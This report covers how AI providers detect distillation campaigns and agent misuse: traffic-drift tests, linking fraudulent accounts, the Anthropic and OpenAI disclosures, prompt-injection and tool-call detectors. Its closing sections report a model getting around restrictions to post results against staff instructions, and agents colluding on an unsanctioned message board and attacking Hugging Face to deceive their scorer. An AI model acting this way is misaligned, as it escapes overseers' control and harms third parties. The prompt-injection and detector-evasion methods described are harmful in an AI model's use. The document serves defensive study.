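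The misses are more likely due to the use of real users' prompts, which resemble honest traffic, than to the small windows of 50 requests. If an attacker's requests have the same distribution as honest ones, the true MMD is zero, and a larger window won't help. Windows of 50 requests were also enough to catch all the generated traffic, and in the earlier study, windows of 100 were enough to catch nearly all pure attack traffic.

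Avoiding detection this way didn't clearly make the attacker's copy much worse. In the experiment that tested the detectors, the copy trained on requests from the pool averaged 57.6% on six standard tests, and the copy trained on generated requests averaged 63.3%. With a different pair of models, the copy trained on requests from the pool scored slightly higher, 61.1% to 59.1%.

The benchmark also reports no false positives for MMD, but it tested only four normal windows. A detector that flags a quarter of all normal windows would still have a 32% chance of flagging none of the four.

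Together, the two studies suggest that the test measures unusual subjects and wording, which some but not all copying methods produce. Honest customers produce them too, including the shop that puts its reviews into a template every night.

### When the reference traffic is wrong

The detector relies on attack-free past traffic as a reference. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this assumption by adding attacking requests to the reference traffic and recalculating the threshold.

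| Attack requests in the reference | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack share flagged | Windows with 10% attack share flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 1% attack traffic in the reference, the detector lost about half of its ability to detect the most diluted attacks. With 5%, a window with a 5% attack share matched the reference exactly and passed, while a clean window differed from it and usually set off an alarm. A patient attacker who was active while the provider collected its reference traffic could therefore escape detection later.

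The table also gives a rough idea of what happens when honest use changes. MMD is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which batch contains the extra 5%. The clean windows in the third row differed from the reference only in lacking its 5% of attacking requests, and the detector flagged 62.7% of them. That is close to the 59.7% in the first row, where the windows had the extra requests and the reference didn't. If 5% of a provider's honest traffic moved to a new use as distinctive as the attacks, such as the repetitive coding loops that became popular in December 2025, the detector would probably flag most normal windows until somebody updated the reference.

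None of the experiments includes such a change. The held-out normal requests came from the same datasets as the reference, so the 0.3% false positive rate applies only when customers' habits stay the same. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend regular recalibration, a trusted core of reference traffic and controlled updates. These would help, though frequent updates to any baseline can still cause gradual abuse to be treated as normal.

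### Attack shares far below 5%

The lowest share of attack requests in the experiments was 5%. That would be very high for a large provider that pooled all its traffic, where a single busy attacker might send one request in a thousand, or far fewer.

Diluting attack traffic with normal traffic weakens the signal quickly. If a share ε of the traffic comes from an attacker, the average of any function over the traffic differs from its normal value by ε times the difference that pure attack traffic would produce. The MMD therefore shrinks to ε times its value for pure attack traffic, as *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) also shows. The detector uses the squared MMD, which shrinks to ε² times its full value. This is 1/100 at a 10% share, 1/400 at 5% and 1/10,000 at 1%.

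Even two batches drawn from the same traffic differ a little by chance. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) shows that when MMD is used to fit a statistical model to n observations, contamination matters little if its share is below roughly 1/√n. As a rough guide for detection, this gives a threshold of 2.6% for a window of 1,500 requests. The true limit depends on how distinctive the attacking requests are, but the figure is consistent with the results, in which detection was nearly certain at 10% and unreliable at 5%.

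The random variation in the squared estimate is inversely proportional to the number of requests in the window, so if the attacker's share halves, the window must be four times as large to give the same chance of detection. The required window therefore grows quickly as the share falls below 5%, the share for which a result was measured.

| Attack share | Window needed for about 59% detection | Attacking requests in the window |
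|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1,500 | 75 |
| 1% | 37,500 | 375 |
| 0.1% | 3,750,000 | 3,750 |

A large provider could easily collect 3.75 million requests, but the test in the last row works only if normal traffic stays almost constant. In a window that large, if one honest customer in a thousand changed their habits, the signal would be as strong as the attack's, and ordinary traffic changes by much more than that between a Monday and a Sunday.

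Splitting the traffic by account avoids the dilution. If an attacker sends 0.1% of a provider's requests, all from one account, that account's window contains only attack traffic, and the MMD detector caught every such window in its main experiment. But splitting by account relies on PRADA's assumption that each attacker uses one account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) calls this assumption out of date because real copying campaigns spread their requests over many accounts.

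That paper tests a compromise that keeps the accounts separate but checks whether their subjects change together. Even when the attackers padded their campaigns with other requests, this caught them in 50 to 96% of the weeks held back for testing. It has the same limitation as MMD because it detects a coordinated change of subject rather than copying itself, so a customer who evaluates a model from ten accounts looks the same as someone copying it.

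## Many accounts acting together to copy a model

Copying a model by collecting its answers takes many requests, and the campaigns that AI companies have disclosed spread these requests over hundreds or thousands of accounts. To find such a campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together and what they are collecting. It also has to find out who controls the accounts if it wants to name a culprit.

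### Permitted and adversarial distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls the first model the student and the second the teacher. AI companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the licences of some open models let others do the same. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner, and it often breaks the owner's terms of service.

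The teacher's owner can train the student on the teacher's internal calculations. The original technique, from 2015, trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible output. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article from February 2026, outsiders can't do this through an API because it doesn't give them the information they would need. They can only collect the teacher's text answers and train the student on those.

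A single request rarely shows whether the sender has permission. For example, companies often evaluate a weaker model by asking a strong one to grade its answers. Someone copying the strong model can send the same request and use the grades as training data. The Frontier Model Forum says that every common distillation method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard.

The interactions in adversarial distillation are model-to-model if a model invents the questions or if the student's answers go to the teacher for grading, but not if a script inserts textbook questions into a template.

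People may write the requests without knowing that they are helping to copy a model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a claim that Anthropic made in September 2026 about Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Anthropic said that over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the customers typed those requests themselves, the interactions were human-to-model, although the customers presumably thought they were talking to Kimi.

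In all these cases, knowledge passes from one model to another only later, during training on computers that the provider can't see. The provider therefore has to infer the purpose from the requests.

### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public description of such campaigns. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

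| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests were for | Evidence that Anthropic cites for who sent them |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
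| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but its share of the exchanges was only about 1%. MiniMax's was nearly 80%.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says that laboratories in China get around this through proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts, some on Anthropic's API and some on cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that this happens within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

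That network also mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect. So accounts in the same network don't all have the same purpose. Some people who buy access from a reseller may only want help with homework.

### Linking the accounts

A provider can link accounts through anything that they share, but some shared features are much better evidence than others.

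Similar prompts are often the first clue that accounts are acting together. A program that collects training data usually puts many different tasks into the same template, and the template stays the same when the requests move to a new account. Software can find these prompts by converting each one into a vector, as the tests on batches of text do, and looking for groups of vectors that are close together. But customers of a popular application also share a template, which the application's developer wrote.

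Timing can reveal a program that runs several accounts. Suppose two accounts are each active for 144 minutes of the same eight-hour working day. If they are unrelated, their activity should overlap for about 43 minutes (144 × 144 / 480). An overlap of 140 minutes would suggest that one program controls both. An overlap of almost zero would also suggest this, because a program may make the accounts take turns. Anthropic found coordinated timing and identical patterns across DeepSeek's accounts, and concluded that the accounts were probably splitting the work to send more requests, avoid interruptions and escape detection.

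Shared payment methods, which Anthropic also found on DeepSeek's accounts, are stronger evidence because strangers rarely use the same card. They can still have innocent explanations, such as a company that pays for a separate account for each team.

Network addresses are weaker evidence. Thousands of unrelated people can share one address at a university, and a proxy service can give each of its accounts a different one. A shared address is much stronger evidence when only five accounts use it than when five thousand do.

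A provider can also watch how accounts react when it releases a new model. Anthropic happened to release one during MiniMax's campaign, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers also rush to try new models, so a quick switch would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence would be much stronger if hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts switched together and kept using the same templates.

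If software joins any two accounts that have anything in common, a single busy network address can merge thousands of strangers into one group. The software can reduce this problem by giving more weight to rare features and requiring at least two different kinds of link. But stricter rules will also miss some of the copier's accounts, especially if the proxy service has given each its own card and address. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because, according to Anthropic, it used several types of account and several routes to Claude.

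Once a provider has linked a group of accounts, it can examine their requests together. A test such as MMD is then much more likely to detect copying, because the copying makes up a far larger share of the group's traffic than of the provider's traffic as a whole. If the group turns out to be a reseller's network, the provider still has to separate the copying from the requests of the reseller's other customers, for example by grouping the prompts again by template and subject.

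### One prompt, tens of thousands of times

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt similar to many it has seen. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst who knows both statistics and the subject at hand. The user asks for conclusions drawn from real data, not just a summary or chart, with complete reasoning to support them.

Nothing about this prompt is suspicious. A manager who wanted to know why sales had fallen could write it, and many guides to using AI models recommend prompts of this kind. Even the request for complete reasoning is sensible, since a careful manager would want to check the model's work.

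Suppose 300 accounts together send 30,000 variations of the prompt in a month. Each account sends 100, about three a day, which is unremarkable for someone who works with data. A filter that checks each request separately would pass all 30,000. A reviewer who read one account's whole history would take the user for an analyst who often reuses a prompt.

This is a collective anomaly because it appears only when the provider examines the accounts together. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when such variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The company looks for large volumes concentrated in a few areas, very repetitive structure, and content that would be especially valuable for training a model.

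Volume and repetition would not be enough to identify copying, because a legitimate product can produce both. For example, a small software company might build this prompt into its data-analysis application, which 300 customers each use through their own Anthropic account. Anthropic would again see 30,000 variations from 300 accounts. But these customers would have different payment cards, keep their own working hours and ask about their own businesses. A bakery would ask about bread, and a clinic about waiting times. A copier wants examples that cover the ability as widely as possible, so each of its accounts would probably ask about many industries, and the accounts might share cards or be active at the same times.

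The comparison suggests that links between the accounts should carry more weight than the prompt. It also shows that a copier could disguise itself better by giving each account a plausible business and asking only about that business. This would take more work and make the accounts less interchangeable, but it would remove the most obvious difference between the two groups.

### OpenAI's July 2026 case

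Five months after Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI dealt with a campaign that used even fewer requests per account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models so that the hidden reasoning appeared in readable form. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

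The earliest activity in what OpenAI describes as an effort to copy its models' capabilities dates from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit an extraction pattern, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI then identified related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

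OpenAI said the 16,000 requests weren't necessarily successful. It didn't give a success rate, as Tom's Hardware noted, so the number shows how many times the operators tried but not how much reasoning they obtained.

The two counts of users also measure different things. The 4,000 users sent requests that fit the pattern on those two days, while the 15,000 had some connection to similar prompts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes the larger number as growth in the campaign by 28 July. The Tribune attributes the larger number to further investigation, so many of the extra accounts may have been active already. The apparent size of a campaign depends partly on how many links investigators follow.

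Averages from the disclosed cases show why a limit on each account's volume wouldn't stop this kind of copying.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three laboratories using Claude, all exchanges | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Moonshot passing on its customers' requests to Claude, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
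| Extraction requests to OpenAI, two days | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | Under 4 |

Many people send more than four requests in a lunch break, so four in two days is unremarkable. Some accounts were busier than the averages suggest. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure went through "hundreds" of accounts, or more than 3,400 each on average. That isn't remarkable either if an exchange is one call to the model. Zhu and colleagues measured 8.8 calls per instruction, and at that rate a developer using a coding agent would reach 3,400 calls in fewer than 400 instructions.

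The July requests were easier to recognise by their content, because few ordinary customers need a model's hidden reasoning, while many want help with data analysis. But some people had honest reasons to look for it. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers were testing related weaknesses in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and later told the companies what they had found. Their requests could have closely resembled the operators'. OpenAI says it is unclear whether one actor was behind everything it observed.

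### How well the newer defences work

By the time of its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that people most often set up fraudulently. Since then, both companies have concentrated on protected reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model because it can contain steps that the final answer leaves out.

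Anthropic published its results on 12 October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists three defences: restricting the movement of reasoning data between accounts, blocking extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and penalising persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

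Anthropic estimates that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If distillers used to take a billion tokens a month, they might now take between ten million and a hundred million.

The estimate also depends on how well Anthropic can measure what distillers take. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of data, of which Anthropic recognised 90. If the new defences cut the recognised part by 99% and didn't affect the rest, distillers would still get about 11 units. Anthropic would measure a 99% reduction, but the true reduction would be 89%.

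A fall in extracted reasoning doesn't show that copying has fallen by the same amount. Many of the requests in the February disclosure were for coding and tool use, where a copier can train on the visible answers. KultureGeek adds that copiers may have moved to other providers, whose traffic Anthropic's figure doesn't cover.

Anthropic also reports that its classifier has a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, the classifier would flag fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how long the defences will work.

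In November, OpenAI measured the success rate of simulated attacks, which is the main figure in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Automated attackers, which adapted to the system's behaviour, tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) says that OpenAI used six attacking models. In a second test, the attackers tried to recover the reasoning for the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

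These are large improvements, especially against attackers that adapt. But the model and the safeguards both changed between the two measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A simulated attack also doesn't show how much reasoning real distillers obtain, since they may know tricks that the six attacking models didn't try.

A low success rate matters most to an attacker who needs a lot of data. If each of the 16,000 requests from July had a 54% chance of success, about 8,600 would have worked. At 0.2%, only 32 would have. At that lower rate, an attacker would need about 500 requests for each success, and the failures would give the provider many more chances to notice the attack.

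OKDIARIO reports that, besides blocking, OpenAI acts against the whole network of accounts once it confirms a violation, and shares warning signs with other providers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace rose considerably over the summer. These enforcement counts don't measure how much copying remained, because a proxy service that replaces each account it loses will raise the number of bans without losing much capacity.

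Both companies measured their own defences. KultureGeek points out that nobody independent has audited Anthropic's figures. The two companies' figures also can't be ranked against each other, because Anthropic's main figure is an estimate of data taken from its platform and OpenAI's is the result of an experiment.

### Who controlled the accounts?

Linking accounts to one another is easier than linking them to a company. Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories with high confidence. It relied on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

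The request metadata would be the most persuasive evidence if outsiders could examine it. A network address may lead only to a proxy service, but metadata that leads to a particular researcher is hard to explain unless the researcher was involved or someone was impersonating them. Anthropic describes the metadata without publishing it, so readers have to trust the company's interpretation.

OpenAI has offered less evidence. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI. Johnson found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's post, and when he asked, the company declined to share more "for security reasons". Publishing such evidence would teach operators what to hide, which is a good argument for keeping it private, but without it nobody else can check the accusation. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, so attributing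 all 15,000 accounts to Moonshot would be a mistake.

Even accurate evidence about individuals doesn't show who decided to copy the model. According to Interconnects, the DeepSeek exchanges were very likely the work of a small team that much of the company's training organisation didn't know about.

In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress about activity suggesting that DeepSeek was trying to distil leading American models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of carrying out, between 22 April and 5 June, the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In October, Anthropic said that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had tried to distil Claude's abilities while developing GLM-5.3.

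Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial and the accusations could both be true, since a company's employees can collect another model's outputs without those outputs contributing much to its next model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

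The US government has taken the companies' side. A White House memo accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also issued a warning in September. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

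The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. LawAI, a legal research institute, draws a similar distinction under American law. It thinks a trade secret theft claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts the AI companies describe, and that "theft" would have no limit if it covered every breach of the terms of service. It considers the use of false identities, or other ways around access restrictions, the more serious legal question.

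That distinction is also useful for monitoring, because a provider may be able to prove that 300 accounts with different names belong to one customer, but will find it much harder to prove what the customer did with the answers.

### How much copying helps a rival

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Its post supports this with the number of exchanges and the abilities they targeted, but doesn't measure how much any model improved.

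Interconnects estimates the effect from the quantity of data. It considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, it estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, one stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model, used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens. The newsletter's author, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. The Moonshot and MiniMax data could therefore have improved a model meaningfully.

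The benefit also depends on the skill of the people using the data. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. Much of the training of the best models now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so the copier still has to pay for most of the computing. Interconnects concludes that Anthropic has good reason for concern, but that distillation isn't a crucial factor in what these laboratories can do.

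This seems a fair reading of the February figures, but the number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and the laboratories may have collected far more data than Anthropic noticed. Later campaigns also put more effort into obtaining protected reasoning, which could be worth more per token than ordinary answers.

OpenAI tested that possibility. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first stage of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, OKDIARIO reports, it did better only when both copies could use the most computing tested, and the other copy did better when they had less.

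OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous cyber skills, and the results support a cautious version of this claim. Hidden reasoning helped the student model in some conditions, but the advantage partly disappeared with more training, and a student model can evidently learn a good deal from material that any customer can see.

The case of GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence. Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop it, and cites a US government centre's assessment that it was the most cyber-capable open model to date. But nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without distillation, so the assessment can't show how much distillation contributed to its cyber skills.

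### What the accusing companies stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that compete with cheap or free Chinese ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* points out that both companies were heading towards stock-market listings in the autumn of 2026. Investors will value an AI company more highly if they believe its rivals can keep up only by copying and it has found a way to stop them.

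Anthropic also uses its findings to support restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long favoured. It argues that Chinese laboratories' progress makes the restrictions look ineffective only because people don't see the copying behind it. It also thinks the restrictions limit large-scale copying, which itself requires advanced chips. The first argument depends on how much copying helps, which is the part with the least evidence. On the second, Interconnects suggests that laboratories that can't buy enough chips have more reason to pay for another company's model, because every answer they buy saves them computing. The restrictions may therefore encourage some of the copying that Anthropic wants to prevent.

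The accusations may be true even though the companies making them have a commercial motive. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from the networks it blocked, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. The basic claim that somebody ran thousands of coordinated accounts is fairly credible, because two competing companies have reported similar networks and the independent researchers confirmed the weakness in protected reasoning. The claims about which companies ran the accounts and how much their models gained depend much more on the word of businesses that benefit from being believed.

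## Abnormal exchanges among agents and tools

Thieves and copiers send requests to a provider from outside, but problems can also arise inside a system of agents run by an honest customer with a valid account. Detecting these problems requires monitoring what the agents send to one another and to their tools.

### Five abnormal patterns

Suppose a company uses three agents to book business trips. A planner talks to the employee, a searcher reads hotel websites, and a payer can charge the company's card.

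A hotel's web page might contain text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI model to send the traveller's passport number to an outside address. When the searcher fetches the page, the text enters the model's history. OWASP calls this indirect prompt injection. It works because data and instructions reach a model in the same prompt, whereas a database can keep them separate. A detector can look for tool results that contain commands, but some legitimate data, such as customer-support tickets, also contains many commands. A better warning sign is a sensitive action that comes after the model reads outside material and is unrelated to the employee's request.

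An intruder might also forge or alter a message between agents. For example, the planner might approve a room at £300, and the intruder might change the figure to £3,000 or send the payer an approval the planner never wrote. Comparing the two agents' records would expose either attack, because the planner's copy would be different or missing. Signing each message would also help, though a signature wouldn't show whether a hidden instruction had already misled the planner.

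Agents can get stuck in a runaway loop without an attacker. For example, the searcher asks the planner for a date, the planner asks the searcher which dates are free, and the two continue all night at the company's expense. Repetition, especially of the same call with the same arguments and result, is a better sign of a loop than length alone, since some ordinary coding instructions also lead to dozens of calls. OWASP also recommends limits on the whole chain of calls. If each agent had only its own limit of 100 calls, ten agents could make 1,000 between them.

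An agent can also make calls beyond its assigned task, as the searcher would if it opened the company's salary records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff told a model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub, so the model spent about an hour getting around its restrictions and posted them there. Coding agents routinely post to GitHub, so a monitor could recognise this post as abnormal only if it had access to the staff's instructions.

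Finally, agents may communicate in ways that nobody approved. The planner and searcher have to exchange messages, but it would be abnormal for the searcher to start leaving notes in a shared folder for another department's agents. Possible signs include two agents communicating for the first time, or several agents reading and writing in a place they have no reason to share.

### Recording a session as a graph

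To find these patterns, an investigator needs to know which exchanges belong to the same job. A trace records the events of one job, listing each event's identifier and the identifier of the event that led to it.

| Event | Follows from | What happened |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | – | The employee asks the planner for a hotel in Leeds |
| 2 | 1 | The planner asks the searcher for available rooms |
| 3 | 2 | The searcher reads a hotel's web page |
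| 4 | 3 | The searcher opens the employee's passport scan |
| 5 | 4 | The searcher sends a message to an outside address |

Drawing each event as a point and each link as a line turns the trace into a graph. Events 3, 4 and 5 are each routine for the system, because hotels often want passport details. But the path through them is suspicious, because it runs from an outsider's text to private data and then out of the company.

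If the searcher hands event 5 to a separate emailing agent, and the software starts a new trace without recording where the request came from, the log will contain two jobs: one in which an agent read a web page and a passport, and another in which an agent sent an email. A detector that examines one job at a time will probably pass both. Making it more sensitive wouldn't help much, because the evidence was in the link between the jobs, which the software didn't record. An investigator could try to restore the link from the times of the events, but if 200 jobs were running in that minute, there would be 200 candidates.

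### Tool calls with and without their content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested whether such graphs help detect attacks. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used format for agents' calls to outside tools.

The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, drawn from 80 tasks such as managing a calendar or searching the web. The attacks changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both (82% of cases). For example, an attacker might replace a file path or change a safety check's result from true to false.

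The detector works as follows:

1. Each tool call becomes a point in the graph, and a line joins it to the next call.
2. A second kind of line joins two calls if text from the first one's result reappears in the later one's arguments. The software looks for the first 50 characters of the result, or for any of its first five words that has more than four characters.
3. In the metadata version, each point carries the tool's name, the length of the result and a number calculated from the arguments. In the content version, it carries two vectors from a sentence encoder, one for the arguments and one for the result.
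4. A graph neural network combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours, does this a second time, and then classifies the whole session as normal or attacked.

The second step shows how easily a link can be missed. The software ignores results longer than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches, so an agent could copy a two-page document into an email without creating a link of this kind. Translating the document first would probably prevent a match too.

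Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Information used | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---:|
| Graph neural network | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Graph neural network | Content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | 0.896 |
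| Logistic regression, without the graph | Content | 0.917 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), without the graph | Content | 0.975 |

Content made the largest difference because the attacks mostly changed what the calls contained, not which tools were called. The metadata therefore held little evidence of the attacks.

The graph added almost nothing, and the best detector didn't use it. The attacks in this dataset left traces in the text of individual calls, so a detector could find them without knowing how the calls were connected. Links could still matter in cases like the passport example, where each call looks normal and only the path is suspicious, but the dataset wasn't designed to test these.

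The words "on new tasks" in the table matter because a detector can score much higher on tasks it saw in training. Researchers often split sessions at random between training and testing, so sessions of the same task end up in both groups. A detector can then score well by learning which tools go with which task. Zavrak also tried a task-disjoint split, in which no task appears in both groups. For one type of graph network, the score with metadata fell from 0.898 to 0.640, and the score with content fell from 0.992 to 0.891. A provider whose customers keep inventing new uses for agents should expect scores closer to the lower figures.

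Even the best detector, XGBoost, would raise mostly false alarms in normal traffic, where attacks are rare. It caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the normal ones, but about 86% of the sessions in the dataset were attacked. If only one session in 200 were attacked, about 6% of the flagged sessions would be attacked ones, at the same detection and error rates.

Detection also depends on the type of attack. In one test run, the graph network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the vector, and an agent that opens the wrong file on its own initiative may change it just as little.

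All the attacked sessions came from a single model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the content detectors may have learned to recognise that model's style as well as the attacks. On a second dataset with shorter sessions, no detector scored above 0.784. The method also needs the whole session before it can classify it, so it is suitable for an audit but too late to stop the passport number from leaking.

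### ANT: high accuracy, many missed attacks

Some observers can't read the content. A company's network administrator, for example, may see only encrypted traffic between the staff's agents and the internet. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how well such an observer could recognise misuse from the size, direction and timing of packets. AgentPrint uses the same kind of evidence to identify agents.

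The researchers recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks. Seventeen tasks were legitimate, such as answering questions or fixing code. The other three were to attack a website, write malicious code and try to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. They then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods on 209 runs, 189 benign and 20 malicious.

All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Both facts can hold because accuracy counts every correct answer, and most of the runs were benign:

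accuracy = (recall × malicious share) + ((1 − false positive rate) × benign share).

Of the 209 test runs, 20 were malicious, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about the other 189, an accuracy of 90.4%. Its recall and false positive rate would both be zero. FlowLens, one of the tested methods, caught four of the malicious runs and raised no false alarms, which gives 193 correct answers and an accuracy of 92.3%. AWF, another method, caught three. Its accuracy was 90.4%, the same as that of the program that flags nothing, so it must also have flagged three benign runs.

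The methods differed mostly in which kinds of misuse they could detect. Four of them detected nearly every attack on a website but none of the runs that involved malicious code or sandbox escape. Attacking a website involves sending it many unusual requests, which change the pattern of packets. An agent that writes malicious code exchanges messages with its model and edits files, as any coding agent does, and encryption hides the difference in content.

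Some methods did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, originally designed to recognise which website a person is visiting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs with two false alarms. Zavrak may have found poor results for metadata because the attackers in that study changed a few details of an otherwise normal task. In ANT the agent's whole task was malicious, which can affect the timing and volume of everything it does.

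The better ANT results still need cautious interpretation because there were only 20 malicious runs, so each one changes recall by five percentage points. Li and colleagues also split the runs at random within each task, so the methods were tested on the same three kinds of misuse they had trained on. Zavrak's comparison suggests that they would do worse on a kind that was not in the training data.

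### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest real example of unsanctioned communication happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving messages for one another in an internal service they used to install software.

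Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

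The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't produce a working attack. They looked for a way to deceive the program that scored them, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how that program worked. Once the attack began, the board drew in more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours beforehand.

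Several kinds of evidence were available at different levels.

A single call often revealed little. For example, an agent could leave a note by creating a folder and putting the message in the folder's name, which might look like ordinary use of the service.

The agents' written reasoning was much more revealing, and a monitor that read it could have detected the attack without statistics. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote when it found the others. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

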